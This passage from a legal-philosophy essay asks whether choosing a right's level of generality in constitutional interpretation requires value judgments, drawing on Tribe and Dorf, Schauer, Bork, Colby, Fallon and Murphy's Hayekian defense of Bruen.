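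A value judgment here means a judgment about what is good, just or politically legitimate, for example that marriage deserves more protection than biological fatherhood. The everyday sense of "judgment" is broader and covers any decision that requires thought and can't be made by a mechanical procedure. A doctor uses this kind of judgment to decide from an X-ray whether a bone is broken, which is not a moral question.

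### The same gap in arithmetic and science

One objection is that the argument proves too much. Any finite set of examples in any subject fits many rules, yet people learn to add and to name colors without relying on their moral values.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date, say January 1, 2050, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But a person who believes the second expects emeralds first dug up in 2050 to be blue. Goodman argued that the date in its definition doesn't rule out "grue", because whether a word needs a date depends on the vocabulary one starts with. People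 who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". He instead favored "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have relied on it in many more past predictions.

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), imagined a pupil who has learned to count in twos but, after 1,000, writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists he is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke developed this into a puzzle about addition in 1982. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. All her past sums fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. She now works out 68 + 57 and says 125. Kripke's skeptic asks what fact about her past shows that she meant addition all along, so that 5 would be the wrong answer.

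Premises 2, 3 and 4 are true of these cases too. The examples fit several rules, the rules give different answers to the next question, and logic does not determine which rule to use. A child who adds 68 and 57 is in this position but is clearly not making a value judgment. Underdetermination alone therefore cannot make the choice of a level a value judgment.

### What people share

Tribe and Dorf's article contains an answer to the objection, although they do not discuss grue or quaddition. They cite Wittgenstein on a closely related problem, but they cite Kripke only on a different question, which properties are essential to a thing.

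A reader of *Great Expectations* has to know English. A publisher could include a guide to English with the novel, but the reader would have to decode the guide too, and any guide to that guide would have the same problem. Readers must therefore supply some of the meaning themselves. Communication works because people assume that they all supply the same meaning. Two people can look at an animal and call it an elephant without worrying that neither can check what the other experiences.

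The Constitution's authority depends on further assumptions. Tribe and Dorf imagine some law professors who draft a rival constitution, with a clause that places it above all other American law. The real Constitution has such a clause too, so the clause cannot explain why only the real one binds Americans. It binds them because of beliefs about history and political theory, including the belief that one generation may bind the next. People dispute these beliefs, whereas hardly anyone seriously doubts that there is an external world with elephants in it. Some ask, for example, why they should obey a document adopted without consulting women, slaves or people without property.

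On this account, law differs from ordinary language only in degree. Shared assumptions settle the meaning of "plus" so completely that nobody notices them. They also settle much in law, but litigants dispute the questions they leave open.

The legal philosopher Schauer, in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why court cases look this way. According to the selection hypothesis, people mostly litigate disputes in which both sides have a plausible legal argument. A driver caught at 80 miles an hour in a 55 zone seldom has one, so the case seldom reaches an appeals court. Schauer warns against drawing conclusions about rules in general from court cases, because they are an unrepresentative sample.

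Tribe and Dorf's answer explains why arithmetic causes no trouble, but it wrongly treats agreement as the test of whether a choice involves a value judgment. People disagree about many questions that don't involve values, and they share many value judgments.

| | Nearly everyone agrees | People disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Not a moral or political question | 68 + 57 = 125 | Whether American law had a long tradition against abortion before *Roe* |
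| A moral or political question | A father's race should not affect his rights | Whether a marriage should outweigh a natural father's bond with his child |

Premise 6 holds only if the choice of level in a litigated case belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. Litigation shows only that something in the case belongs in the right-hand column. Two judges might both accept Scalia's rule and disagree only about what the old abortion statutes provided, which a historian could in principle settle.

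### Language, relevance and evidence

Someone who rejects "grue" relies on a norm about evidence, and someone who rejects quaddition relies on a norm about what "plus" means. Neither norm concerns justice. Some choices of a level of generality in law may also rest on norms unrelated to justice, in which case they would be judgments but not value judgments.

Language provides the clearest examples. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a badly drafted federal statute required filing "before December 31", and the plaintiffs filed on December 31. The Court enforced the literal deadline. Seeing that the filing was late under the statute's words required no moral views. Whether a judge should follow those words when the drafters had plainly made a mistake was a different question, and some justices dissented. Schauer treats what result a rule indicates as a claim about language, and whether an official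 must reach that result as a claim about authority. He adds that even a vague instruction such as "be honorable" can be quite definite in a community that shares an understanding of honorable conduct. An outsider could learn that understanding and apply it correctly without admiring it.

Judgments of relevance are harder to classify. In a 1949 case about trucks with loudspeakers, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that each medium of expression is a law unto itself. Tribe and Dorf ask whether courts would then need separate laws for compact discs and phonograph records. A judge who applies the record cases to compact discs has moved to a more general description, such as "recorded sound", but it would be odd to call this a moral or political decision. If the point of free speech is to protect what people communicate, the technology used to play the disc is irrelevant.

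That conclusion depends on having settled what free speech is for. In *Michael H.*, the months Michael spent with Victoria matter a great deal if courts protect parents in order to preserve the bonds that children have formed, but much less if the aim is to shield marriages from outside claims. Once someone has fixed the purpose, which features of a case bear on it is often a factual question, but fixing the purpose may well require a value judgment.

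Wide agreement can also hide a value judgment. Tribe and Dorf say that almost everyone would treat the race of the parties as a nonessential fact in *Griswold*. They are surely right, but that agreement is a moral achievement rather than a fact about language, since states were enforcing bans on interracial marriage until 1967.

A defender of premise 6 might reply that simplicity, accuracy and consistency are values too, and philosophers of science often call them epistemic values. This reply saves the premise, but relying on values of this kind is no reason to object to a judge's choice. Critics of *Lochner* complained that judges had imposed their economic views on elected legislatures, and nobody would make that complaint about a judge who preferred the simpler of two explanations of the evidence.

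Tribe and Dorf leave some room for choosing a level without making a value judgment. They describe the criteria for choosing as political and moral, but add that they are also "legal" insofar as lawyers train in a particular method of reasoning. They also argue that judges with this training can generalize from earlier cases "without merely imposing their own values". If legal training lets a judge work out a level as training in arithmetic lets someone work out a sum, the judge might reach it without asking what is good or just.

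A judge may also report a value without holding it, as an anthropologist can establish that a village prizes hospitality without prizing it personally. Scalia relied on this possibility when he wrote of discerning society's views. The judge's conclusion is then a factual one about values, which someone with opposite values could check. This leaves open whether the evidence about a society is ever clear enough to support such a conclusion.

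### Choosing a level and choosing a method

A judge can choose a level of generality case by case, or choose a method and apply it to every case. Schauer describes this as the difference between deciding retail and deciding wholesale. A judge who decides retail asks each time whether following the rule would be best, all things considered, so the rule is only one reason among many. A judge who decides wholesale resolves in advance to follow the rule in the next 10, 100 or 10,000 cases and does not reopen the question.

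Some legal realists, early twentieth-century writers who doubted that rules control what judges do, thought the wholesale decision was psychologically impossible. Schauer answers with cases in which judges reached results they disliked. For example, a significant number of American courts once allowed people who had caused a relative's death to inherit from that relative, because no statute barred it, even though the judges accepted the principle that no one should profit from a wrong.

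A judge who follows a rule wholesale can therefore reach a level of generality without making a value judgment in the case. Any value judgment came earlier, when someone, not necessarily the judge, adopted the rule. Schauer gives the example of a police officer who must get a court order before conducting electronic surveillance. The officer may be convinced, perhaps correctly, that surveillance without an order would do more good than harm this time. Most people would still deny the officer the power to revise the rule, because they think that power belongs to someone else.

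The extreme case is a court that always flips a coin, with heads for the narrower of two proposed descriptions and tails for the broader. This procedure treats everyone alike, and the judge's idea of the good has no effect on the result, so it is neutral in application and in derivation. But anyone who defended it would have to explain why a person's liberty should depend on luck, and an appeal to speed or equal chances would persuade few people. Somebody would also have to pick the two descriptions, since even an act with four listed features has 16 possible descriptions.

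Once someone has listed the features that count, a rule of always choosing the narrowest description is as mechanical as a coin flip. A rule of always choosing the broadest is equally mechanical, but it favors the opposite parties. Manning (2017), in *Justice Scalia and the Idea of Judicial Restraint*, gives a more realistic example. The Court in *Michael H.* could have adopted a rule that anyone with a plausible claim to be a child's father has a right to genetic testing. That rule would have constrained judges tightly and helped Michael, so a desire to constrain judges is no reason to prefer Scalia's rule.

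Schauer defends rules by comparing how many mistakes different procedures produce. Rules produce some bad results, but so do officials who try to find the best result every time. If, hypothetically, one procedure produced six mistakes in a thousand cases and the other produced ten, the first would be better, even if a wise judge could have spotted each of the six. Schauer does not claim that rules always produce fewer mistakes. This defense depends more on politics than it first seems to, because counting mistakes requires a standard for what a mistake is, and Schauer acknowledges that the standard comes from whoever is recommending the procedure. People who disagree about whether the Constitution protects contraception would also disagree about whether Griswold's victory was a mistake.

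In a footnote, Schauer says he disagrees with Scalia's view of rules but is in a way glad that Scalia holds it, given Scalia's moral and political opinions. He suggests that people who want judges to respond freely to the facts of each case should ask whether they would want Scalia to do so. How much freedom people would give judges may depend on which judges they have in mind.

### One value, openly adopted

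Defenders of neutrality could accept all of this and reply that openly adopting a single value is a small concession. A judge committed to restraint, predictability or democracy would make that one value judgment and then follow the method it supports.

Scalia (1989) took a similar approach in his lecture *Originalism: The Lesser Evil*. He admitted that the historical sources are sometimes vast and unreliable, and that the work may suit historians better than lawyers. He also admitted that originalism might be too harsh to accept, since it might overturn settled precedents or permit practices now regarded as inhumane. He preferred it because he thought the alternative encouraged a weakness in judges. In a passage that Manning quotes, he wrote that people find it very difficult to distinguish the political values they personally think most important from those that are fundamental to their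 society. A judge told to enforce society's fundamental values will therefore tend to enforce her own without noticing. This argument requires only that originalism give judges fewer opportunities to mistake their own values for the law, not that it be free of value judgments.

Manning finds the same idea behind originalism and the most-specific-tradition rule, and he calls it the anti-discretion principle. It requires judges to base their decisions on something outside their own will, such as a text, its original meaning, a long legal tradition or a widespread social practice. Scalia accepted that applying almost any standard takes some judgment, but he objected to decisions that no outside standard meaningfully controls.

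Restraint, predictability and democracy do not all support the same method. Predictability is no reason to prefer "always the narrowest" to "always the broadest". Democracy may be a reason to prefer leaving doubtful questions to legislatures, but that preference needs its own defense. Restraint, as Manning uses the word, may oblige a judge to strike down a popular law when the constitutional text requires it, so it differs from deference to legislatures. Critics can therefore dispute which of the three values to adopt as well as whether to adopt any.

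Manning also asks where the anti-discretion principle comes from. By Bork's standard, it should itself have a source in the Constitution. Scalia examined eighteenth-century sources at length on other questions, but he did not rest this principle mainly on historical evidence about the power of judges. Manning thinks it is closer to political theory, or perhaps to a broad inference from the democratic ideal behind much of the Constitution.

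Applying the principle also takes discretion. Scalia thought courts should hardly ever enforce the limit on how much lawmaking power Congress may give government agencies, because every statute leaves some policy to those who carry it out and judges have no principled way to say how much is too much. Yet he helped establish that people who sue in federal court must show a sufficiently concrete and imminent injury, and what counts as sufficient is also a question of degree. Manning concedes that the question of how much discretion is too much may have no meaningful answer.

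Scalia conceded, in a passage that Tribe and Dorf quote, that American courts would not uphold public flogging or the branding of hands even if these were certainly acceptable punishments in 1791. A judge who departs from the method when its results are intolerable must decide which results are intolerable, and that is a value judgment about a particular case. Adopting a value once and for all therefore avoids such judgments only if the judge is prepared to accept every result, including flogging.

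Manning makes a modest claim for what Scalia achieved. He cites Justice Felix Frankfurter's remark that a legal standard can set a "mood" even when it does not guarantee consistent results. By exposing discretion in doctrines that had seemed objective, Scalia may have made his colleagues more aware of it and obliged them to explain themselves. That would be a useful discipline, but it would not determine which level a judge should choose.

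A judge who openly adopts one value may meet some demands for neutrality but not others. If she keeps to her method even when it hurts her own side, she gives Wechsler most of what he asked for. She may also satisfy Bork's demand that judges keep their own conception of the good out of individual cases, provided her method settles the level of generality. But she has no neutral answer for a citizen who rejects the value and asks why it should govern everyone.

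Much like Scalia, Tribe and Dorf adopt a contested value when they choose a method. They write that the basic choice is whether to emphasize the conservative functions of the liberty and equality clauses or their potential to generate "critique and change". The Constitution's text, structure and history don't settle this choice, they say, so judges must justify it on other grounds and then draw as much guidance as they can from the text in carrying it out. They disagree with Scalia about which value to adopt and how well each method constrains judges.

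### The strong and weak versions of the thesis

Not every choice of level is a value judgment. Treating compact discs like phonograph records need not be one, and following a coin toss is not one either. These examples do not refute two narrower claims about contested cases, in which informed people accept the results of the settled cases but disagree about how broadly to describe the right. Both claims concern anchors, such as text, history, purpose or the reasons given in earlier decisions, not arbitrary devices like a coin toss.

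The strong version of the argument is that in a contested case, no interpreter can use an anchor to settle on a single level of generality without making a contested moral or political judgment.

The weak version of the argument is that even if an interpreter can fix the level of generality without making a value judgment, nobody can justify the basis for that choice over its rivals without relying on a contested moral or political value.

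The strong version of the argument is that no level of generality can be derived neutrally. The weak version is only that the method for choosing a level cannot be justified neutrally. Both are compatible with judges applying the chosen level or method neutrally.

To test the strong version, one could give people with opposed values the same anchor and the same contested case, and see what they have to decide before they reach a level. If they all reach the same level by settling only questions of language, fact or evidence, the strong version is false for that anchor in that case. Whether they agree is not enough to settle the question, because people who agree might share a value that others reject, and people who disagree might be disagreeing about history.

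To refute the weak version, someone would have to defend an anchor on grounds that people could accept whatever they thought about democracy, liberty and the authority of past generations. The defenses based on restraint, predictability and fewer mistakes all fail this test, but that does not prove that every defense would.

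## Using the wording to set the level

Bork answered Brest's criticism by arguing that the Constitution's words already come with a level of generality, so a judge does not have to choose one. *The Sacrifice of the New Originalism* (Colby 2011) quotes him as writing that a judge looks for the meaning of a text, which includes "finding its degree of generality, which is part of its meaning." If he was right, judges with opposed politics could find the same level in the same clause, and the strong version of Tribe and Dorf's argument would be false wherever that level decides the case.

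He was clearly right about some clauses. The Constitution requires a president to be at least 35. As a parody, the originalist Michael Stokes Paulsen once described this requirement more broadly, as one of maturity, and argued that the minimum should rise as people live longer, to 59½. Colby says no reputable opponent of originalism would argue this way. The framers could have written "mature" but wrote a number, so a judge who applies the broader description replaces the rule. A judge can see this without any view about how old presidents ought to be.

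Other clauses contain no numbers. The Sixth Amendment guarantees a "speedy" trial, and the Fourteenth forbids a state to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". Bork meant his answer to cover these clauses too, but it helps a judge less with them.

### The procedure

To take the level from the wording, an interpreter follows three steps:

1. Establish what the words meant at the time of adoption.
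2. Ask how general that meaning was.
3. Apply the words at that level of generality, not at a narrower or broader one.

Establishing the old meaning is a historical task that readers of any politics can do using books from the period. Article IV promises the states federal protection against "domestic Violence". Today the phrase usually refers to assaults within a household, but in 1787 it meant riots and civil unrest, so the clause doesn't oblige the federal government to pay for a state's program against spousal abuse.

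Comparing what the drafters wrote with what they could have written helps show how general the meaning was. Colby notes that almost all other constitutions list the grounds on which the state may not discriminate. The Equal Protection Clause has no list and does not mention race, although the Fifteenth Amendment, adopted two years later to protect the right to vote, does. One contributor to an exchange at Law & Liberty argues that lawmakers who choose particular words also choose a level of generality. A judge who reads the clause as banning only racial discrimination therefore has to explain why its wording is broader.

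### Bork's formula

Bork wanted to keep *Brown* without letting judges put whatever they liked under "equality", so he proposed that a judge should choose a level of generality no higher than the Constitution's words, structure and history "fairly" support. Tribe and Dorf replied, "This isn't a solution. This is the problem restated." They argue that words can usually fairly support a wide variety of conclusions.

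The formula does limit how general a reading can be, but several levels may fall within that limit. The clause could guarantee equality for black citizens, equality among races, or equality among all the groups that laws single out. Segregated schools violate all three guarantees, so wanting to keep *Brown* is no reason to choose one over another. The three readings lead to different results when a white applicant challenges affirmative action or a woman challenges a law that favors men.

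Bork himself did not stop at race. Colby notes that, at the Senate hearings on his nomination to the Supreme Court, he accepted that the clause could protect against sex discrimination, although its framers had not expected this. But as Segall, in *Professor Peter Smith and Originalism as Levels of Generality*, points out, any identifiable group can make a strong argument under the clause once its subject is equality. Where to stop depends on the word "fairly", and Bork gave no test for it. (He relied on democracy to break ties, which adds a default rule to the wording.)

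### A three-year wait for trial

Bork thought judges were on firmer ground with the rights the Constitution lists. Deciding how far those rights extend "starts from a solid base", he wrote, while the tests for unlisted liberties were "pretty vaporous stuff". Tribe and Dorf reply with the example of a jailed defendant whose murder trial busy courts delayed for three years. The Sixth Amendment does not list a right to a trial within three years. They argue that Bork's view implies a court has created a right if it rules for the defendant.

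The three steps leave some questions open. Suppose a historian confirms that "speedy" meant in 1791 roughly what it means now, quick or without needless delay. The word is also clearly general, since it applies to all criminal prosecutions, however serious the charge. The judge must still decide whether three years is quick for a murder trial, and whether a shortage of judges and courtrooms excuses the delay. That last question is about whether the defendant or the public should bear the burden of the shortage, and knowing more about the meaning of "speedy" won't answer it.

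In *Barker v. Wingo* (1972) the Supreme Court refused to define the right to a speedy trial as a set number of months. It told judges to weigh the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the defendant had asserted the right, and how much harm the delay had done. Crowded courts count against the government under this test, though less heavily than deliberate delay. These factors are sensible, but nobody could have derived them from the word "speedy".

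Tribe and Dorf ask why a judgment that three years, three decades or three months is not speedy should be any less subjective than a judgment that "liberty" includes having sex without having children. They overstate the point by including three decades, since anyone who understands the word knows that a thirty-year wait is not speedy. But "liberty" has clear cases too, since locking people in a cell takes it away. Bork could more fairly have said that "speedy" at least limits the right to one subject, the timing of trials, whereas "liberty" could concern almost any part of life. Listing a right narrows the questions a judge faces, but the judge still has to answer the ones that remain.

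Tribe and Dorf use a Los Angeles ordinance to test whether a judge could avoid such questions by striking down only laws that flatly contradict the text. The ordinance banned "all First Amendment activities" in the city's airport, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1987, as almost anyone would have expected. Yet on a strictly literal reading it could stand, because it banned speech and similar activities in only one place, and the First Amendment expressly restrains only Congress. So even in this case, a judge who strikes down the ordinance has to rely on more than the words of the text.

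### From intentions to public meaning

Early originalists relied less on the wording than on what the framers had intended, usually on the very question before the court. Raoul Berger, one of the best known, concluded that the Fourteenth Amendment did not outlaw segregation because its framers had not intended it to. This method produces narrow rights and, at least in theory, definite answers.

Critics objected that the many framers had different intentions. They also found evidence that the framers did not expect later generations to interpret the Constitution by those intentions. Scalia also objected that people can't obey a law whose meaning its authors kept to themselves. He thought government by unexpressed intent was worse than Nero posting edicts too high on the pillars to read easily.

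In 1986 Scalia urged originalists to speak of original meaning instead of original intent. Many originalists now look for the original public meaning, which is what a reasonable and informed reader would have understood the words to mean when they were adopted. Bork accepted the change. He wrote that if someone found a letter in which George Washington told his wife that he had meant something unusual by the power to lay taxes, it would not alter our reading of the Constitution.

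After the change, the framers' expectations no longer set the level of generality, because lawmakers can be wrong about how their own words apply. A town that bans poisonous plants from its playgrounds has banned oleander, even if every council member thought oleander harmless. Originalists can likewise say that the framers of the Fourteenth Amendment enacted a principle that condemns segregation, although many of them expected it to continue.

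The comparison holds only up to a point. A chemist can establish that oleander is poisonous, but whether separate schools deny equality depends partly on facts about the schools and partly on what equality requires, which is a moral and political question.

### Interpretation and construction

Later originalists accept that the meaning of a clause is often not enough to decide a case. Lawrence Solum, a leading theorist of original public meaning, therefore distinguishes interpretation (working out what the words mean) from construction (deciding what their meaning leaves open).

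Solum's account of vagueness explains why research into the words can fail to settle a question. "Cool" is ambiguous because it can refer to temperature or to social attractiveness, and the context usually shows which. "Tall" is vague because, although everyone knows what it means, reasonable people can disagree about whether someone of six feet two is tall, and no dictionary will settle it. "Speedy" is vague in the same way, so the four factors in *Barker* are a construction. Strict scrutiny is also a construction, since the Constitution does not mention compelling reasons and judges devised the test to put its general guarantees into effect.

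Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, tells judges to apply whatever the text states, whether a rule, a standard, or a principle. He argues that the principles behind a clause "should be as general as the text itself." His argument is the clearest version of the reply that the interpreter finds the level instead of choosing it. Following it would also keep a judge from quietly narrowing "equal protection" to whatever the framers had in mind. Richard Kay, who defends the older focus on intentions, objects that a text may not specify any level, however closely a judge studies its language.

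Even if Balkin is right, judges who agree on the level may still disagree about what to do next. Balkin would let each generation work out general principles in light of its own values. Randy Barnett, a libertarian, would have judges presume in favor of liberty. Keith Whittington would leave the matter to elected officials. All three could agree on what "equal protection" meant in 1868 and how general it was, and then decide a case differently. As Colby points out, original meaning cannot settle which theory is right, because each theory is about what to do when original meaning does not settle a case. A judge who distinguishes interpretation from construction can see where a value judgment enters and at least be open about it.

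### What broad meanings do to constraint

Colby mainly argues that originalists made their theory easier to defend by accepting broad meanings, and in doing so gave up their early promise to constrain judges.

Colby builds on a comparison by the originalist Gary Lawson, who likened the Constitution to an eighteenth-century recipe for fried chicken. Lawson argued that modern cooks who use rosemary where the recipe calls for pepper are amending it, not interpreting it. Colby accepts this for the clause that gives each state two senators. But he says the Equal Protection Clause is more like a recipe that reads, in full, "Prepare and season chicken until tasty," which a cook can follow faithfully by serving tandoori chicken.

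The history of the clause makes the problem concrete. Michael McConnell, a prominent originalist, found some historical support for four ideas of what it guaranteed:

- Government may draw no distinctions by race or other morally irrelevant traits.
- All citizens are equal, but only in a limited set of civil rights.
- Legislatures may not pass special laws for or against a class of people.
- Government may not create or maintain anything like a caste.

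The ban on racial distinctions rules out both segregated schools and affirmative action. The ban on caste rules out segregated schools but may permit affirmative action for a group that the law once subordinated. Neither ban is simply more general than the other. Dorf observes in a later article, which Colby cites, that a rule against subordinating groups also covers laws that discriminate against gay people, while a color-blind rule does not. A judge told to match the generality of the text therefore cannot choose between the two on that basis. Colby concludes that an informed reader in 1868 who knew of the disagreement would have taken the words to enact a commitment to equality too abstract to settle either question.

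Peter Smith, Colby's colleague at George Washington University, makes the same criticism. In Segall's summary, Smith shows that a judice in a same-sex marriage case could ask whether the people who ratified the Fourteenth Amendment would have said it protects same-sex marriage, whether the amendment requires equality, or whether it forbids laws that resemble a caste system. Scalia asked the first question in his *Obergefell* dissent, while Justice Kennedy's majority opinion combined the other two. Segall adds that originalists who read vague clauses broadly are now hard to tell apart from the judges they used to criticize.

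Some originalists accept the flexibility of broad meanings, and Barnett considers it a strength of the Constitution. Others insist that original meaning still constrains judges because it limits the readings available to them. A judge cannot, for example, read the Second Amendment's right to "bear Arms" as protecting only the ownership of stuffed bear limbs, or appeal to a principle behind a clause to contradict its words. Colby answers that nobody proposes such readings, so excluding them achieves little.

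That answer undervalues what wording does. Nobody sues to get California a third senator, and Schauer's selection hypothesis suggests that this is a sign that the words constrain people, even though it leaves judges nothing to decide. Colby is more persuasive about contested cases, the ones Tribe and Dorf's argument concerns. The Supreme Court still promises constraint in those cases. Siegel (2025) finds that it used this promise to justify its turn to the past in *Dobbs*, which overruled *Roe*, and in *Bruen*, a gun-rights case, although prominent academic originalists now question that justification.

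### How much meaning the public shared

Colby assumes that a broad clause has an original meaning, though a very abstract one. Fallon (2021), in *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning*, doubts that clauses usually have more than a "minimal" original meaning, one that follows from language and logic or that nobody disputed. For example, "two" means two when the Constitution gives each state two senators, and the Fourteenth Amendment does not require anyone to eat cornflakes. But originalist judges claim to find much more, such as an answer to whether the First Amendment protects corporate spending on political campaigns.

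Fallon starts from ordinary conversation. If a friend suggests meeting at "our usual spot at the usual time", the listener understands because she knows who is speaking and what the two of them have done before. A constitutional amendment has a varied audience and many authors, who may have meant different things by it. Fallon relies on the historian Eric Foner, who found that ideas such as citizenship and equality were in flux when Congress debated the Fourteenth Amendment. Several members were unsure what its key provisions meant, and during the debates some changed their minds about which rights it should create.

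Originalists usually deal with such disagreement by asking what a reasonable, informed reader would have understood. Fallon objects that the people who disagreed were themselves reasonable and informed. Originalists could count how many people held each view, but he knows of none who has worked out how to do so. Otherwise they must decide which reading was the most reasonable, and that requires a theory of what makes a reading correct. He argues that without such a theory, originalists cannot say what the evidence they collect is evidence of.

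Solum answers that most of the Constitution sets up the structure of government and has a clear meaning. He concedes that some clauses are vague and need construction, but denies that deep uncertainty about original meaning is widespread. Where people disagree about the public meaning, he favors the interpretation that best explains all the evidence. He recommends immersing oneself in the writing of the period and searching large collections of old texts to see how people used a phrase.

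The two disagree over *Bradwell v. Illinois* (1873), in which the Supreme Court voted 8–1 to let Illinois bar women from practicing law. Solum thinks the justices misapplied the Fourteenth Amendment because they held a false belief about women's abilities, and that correcting this belief is enough to reach the right result. Fallon replies that people at the time could reasonably have read the amendment as tolerating some distinctions by sex, since its section on representation in Congress refers to "male" citizens.

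The wording somewhat favors Solum, because the clause protects the privileges of "citizens" and women were citizens. But his explanation works only if the 1873 justices shared his view of what the clause covered and got just the facts wrong. If they thought a citizen's privileges properly differed between men and women, better information about women's abilities might not have changed their reading.

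Fallon's argument is weaker against originalists who claim less. He names Balkin as an exception, because Balkin keeps original meaning thin and leaves the rest to construction. Eric Murphy, a federal judge who uses history to help set the level of generality, also accepts in *F. A. Hayek and Levels of Generality in Constitutional Interpretation* that the text alone often cannot resolve disputes about a provision's meaning.

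### Signs that an interpreter has supplied the level

Wording can exclude some levels of generality, and a number or a precise term can fix one. An interpreter who claims that a general phrase also fixes a level may have added something to the phrase.

One way to check whether the wording sets the level of generality is to restate the interpreter's question in words that fit the text equally well and see whether the answer changes. Steven Calabresi and Livia Fine argue that the clause protecting the "privileges or immunities" of citizens is, in its own way, as specific as the minimum age for presidents. They use it to derive the result in *Loving v. Virginia*, reasoning that because a white citizen in 1868 had the right to marry another white citizen, a black citizen must have the same right. Colby asks instead whether a white citizen in 1868 had the right to marry someone of another race.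 The answer was no, so on this description a black citizen who lacks that right is no worse off. The clause mentions neither race nor marriage, and its words don't favor either description of the right. Colby also notes that Calabresi and Fine cite, as a contrary view, an article Calabresi co-wrote that gives the clause a much broader original meaning.

Another sign is that an interpreter's method changes from case to case. Scalia said that the framers' concrete expectations do not control the meaning of a text, but Colby cites several scholars who found that Scalia often relied on them. An interpreter who treats "equal" as a broad principle in a case about race but as a list of 1868 practices in a case about sex needs a reason beyond the word itself, since it is the same in both cases.

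A limit more exact than the words is also suspicious. If a judge announced that "speedy" means "within 18 months", the number could not have come from the Sixth Amendment. It might still be a good rule, since prosecutors and defendants would know the deadline, but the judge would have to defend it on those grounds.

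## Using history and tradition to set the level

When the words of a clause are too general to set a level, an interpreter can look at how broadly lawmakers, judges and the public treated the right when the clause was adopted, or in the years since. On this view the level is a fact about the past, so judges who disagree about guns or religion could still find the same level in the same records.

### Hayek and rules that nobody designed

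The most developed recent defense comes from Judge Murphy, whose 2026 article draws on the economist and philosopher Friedrich Hayek. Murphy distinguishes the historical question a judge might ask about the level from the policy question of which reading would do the most good. His example of the policy approach is a 1934 case in which the Supreme Court let Minnesota suspend mortgage foreclosures, although the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. According to NYU Law's report on his November 2025 lecture, the Court weighed lenders' rights against the public welfare.

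Hayek believed that nobody had designed the basic rules of property and contract. They grew out of practice, and judges only found them and put them into words. On Murphy's account, a judge who follows Hayek gets from particular traditions to a general rule roughly as follows:

1. Treat the constitutional right as an unwritten rule that existed before the text.
2. Look to past practice for examples of how people applied it.
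3. Reason by analogy from those examples, as common-law judges do, to the rule behind them.
4. Apply that rule today, even where the consequences are unwelcome.

Murphy's model is *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), in which the Court struck down New York's strict limits on carrying handguns. The Court treated the Second Amendment as confirming an older right to bear arms for self-defense, and it compared modern gun laws with old ones instead of weighing the state's reasons. Baude and Leider (2024), in *The General Law Right to Bear Arms*, defend *Bruen* on similar grounds and argue that its method, properly understood, is less mechanical than many lower courts have thought.

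Hayek's theory gives a judge a reason to look for a rule broader than any single example, but it doesn't specify how much broader the rule should be. He wanted rules general enough to give each person a sphere of free action. "People may keep guns for self-defense" fits that description, and so does the same rule with an exception for people a court has found dangerous.

Hayek's theory is also in some tension with *Bruen*. Hayek called his rules "purpose independent", since nobody adopted them to achieve a goal, whereas *Bruen* requires judges to ask why past legislatures restricted guns. Murphy could answer that the right is the undesigned rule and that the restrictions are ordinary legislation, which has purposes. But judges use the restrictions to find the limits of the right, and Hayek's theory offers little help in describing the purposes of those restrictions.

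Hayek valued undesigned rules partly because people who follow them are not obeying another person's will. That is an argument about freedom, and someone who thinks judges should care about consequences can reject it. Murphy's method is therefore still open to the weak version of Tribe and Dorf's argument. But if judges can find the level of generality in the records without using their own values, the method would refute the strong version.

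### Which traditions, and described how

Tribe and Dorf understand why judges turn to tradition, since it lies outside a judge's own values. But they object that Scalia's rule assumes a tradition itself determines how abstractly to describe it.

Judges must first decide which traditions count. The law has never protected behavior merely because it is old. Homosexuality and households outside the nuclear family both have long histories, yet courts did not treat them as protected traditions. In 1879 the Supreme Court called polygamy "odious" to nearly everyone except Mormons and the peoples of Asia and Africa. Tribe and Dorf point out that these exceptions cover most of the world. They think judges tend to recognize the conventions of the middle-class majority, which are an awkward basis for rights that are supposed to protect individuals from majorities.

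A judge could answer that only traditions of legal protection count. Tribe and Dorf test this by asking whether the First Amendment's ban on an establishment of religion embodies a tradition of separating church and state that keeps religious displays off public property. The state laws conflict, since Massachusetts allowed towns to support local churches as late as 1833, while Virginia had enacted Thomas Jefferson's Bill for Religious Liberty before the Constitution was drafted.

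The tradition a judge finds in Virginia also depends on whether the judge examines the law or social attitudes. The text of the bill expresses Enlightenment ideals of toleration, but historians have found that much of its political support came from religious fundamentalists outside the established church. They believed themselves infallible in religious matters but lacked the numbers to establish their own churches, so they allied with Jefferson's supporters out of convenience. A judge who examines social attitudes may therefore find only a political bargain, not a tradition of toleration.

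This example is less damaging than it first appears, because a judge can reasonably say that enacted laws count but their supporters' motives do not, as many judges say about modern statutes. But judges still need a reason for preferring laws to attitudes, and a judge who asks why a legislature passed an old law has to consider something like motives again.

The absence of a law is also hard to interpret. Legislatures began to set minimum wages only after industrialization. (Tribe and Dorf date this to the late nineteenth century, but the first American minimum wage law, in Massachusetts, came in 1912.) A judge of the *Lochner* era might have inferred from the earlier lack of such laws a traditional right to work for any wage. Tribe and Dorf answer that earlier lawmakers had not thought about minimum wages, much less decided that they violated a right. The absence of a law suggests a right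 only if lawmakers had a reason to pass one and held back because they thought they lacked the power.

A long record of restrictive laws also does not prove that there is no right, since governments could then make a violation lawful by repeating it. Tribe and Dorf quote *Walz v. Tax Commission* (1970), in which the Court said that "no one acquires a vested or protected right in violation of the Constitution" by long use. They leave out the Court's next point, that an unbroken practice should not be lightly cast aside, and the Court upheld tax exemptions for churches. Long practice can therefore be evidence of what the Constitution allows, but a judge has to decide how much weight to give it.

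The historical records are also incomplete. Sandefur (2025), in *Originalism and the Illusions of Objectivity*, compares James Madison, who left extensive notes and letters about the Constitution, with David Brearley of New Jersey, a fellow delegate who died in 1790 and left far fewer papers. Nobody recorded the debates at Colorado's constitutional convention of 1876. These gaps matter most to a judge looking for the views of those who wrote a provision, and less to one counting statutes, which usually survive.

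### *Rahimi* and the move to principles

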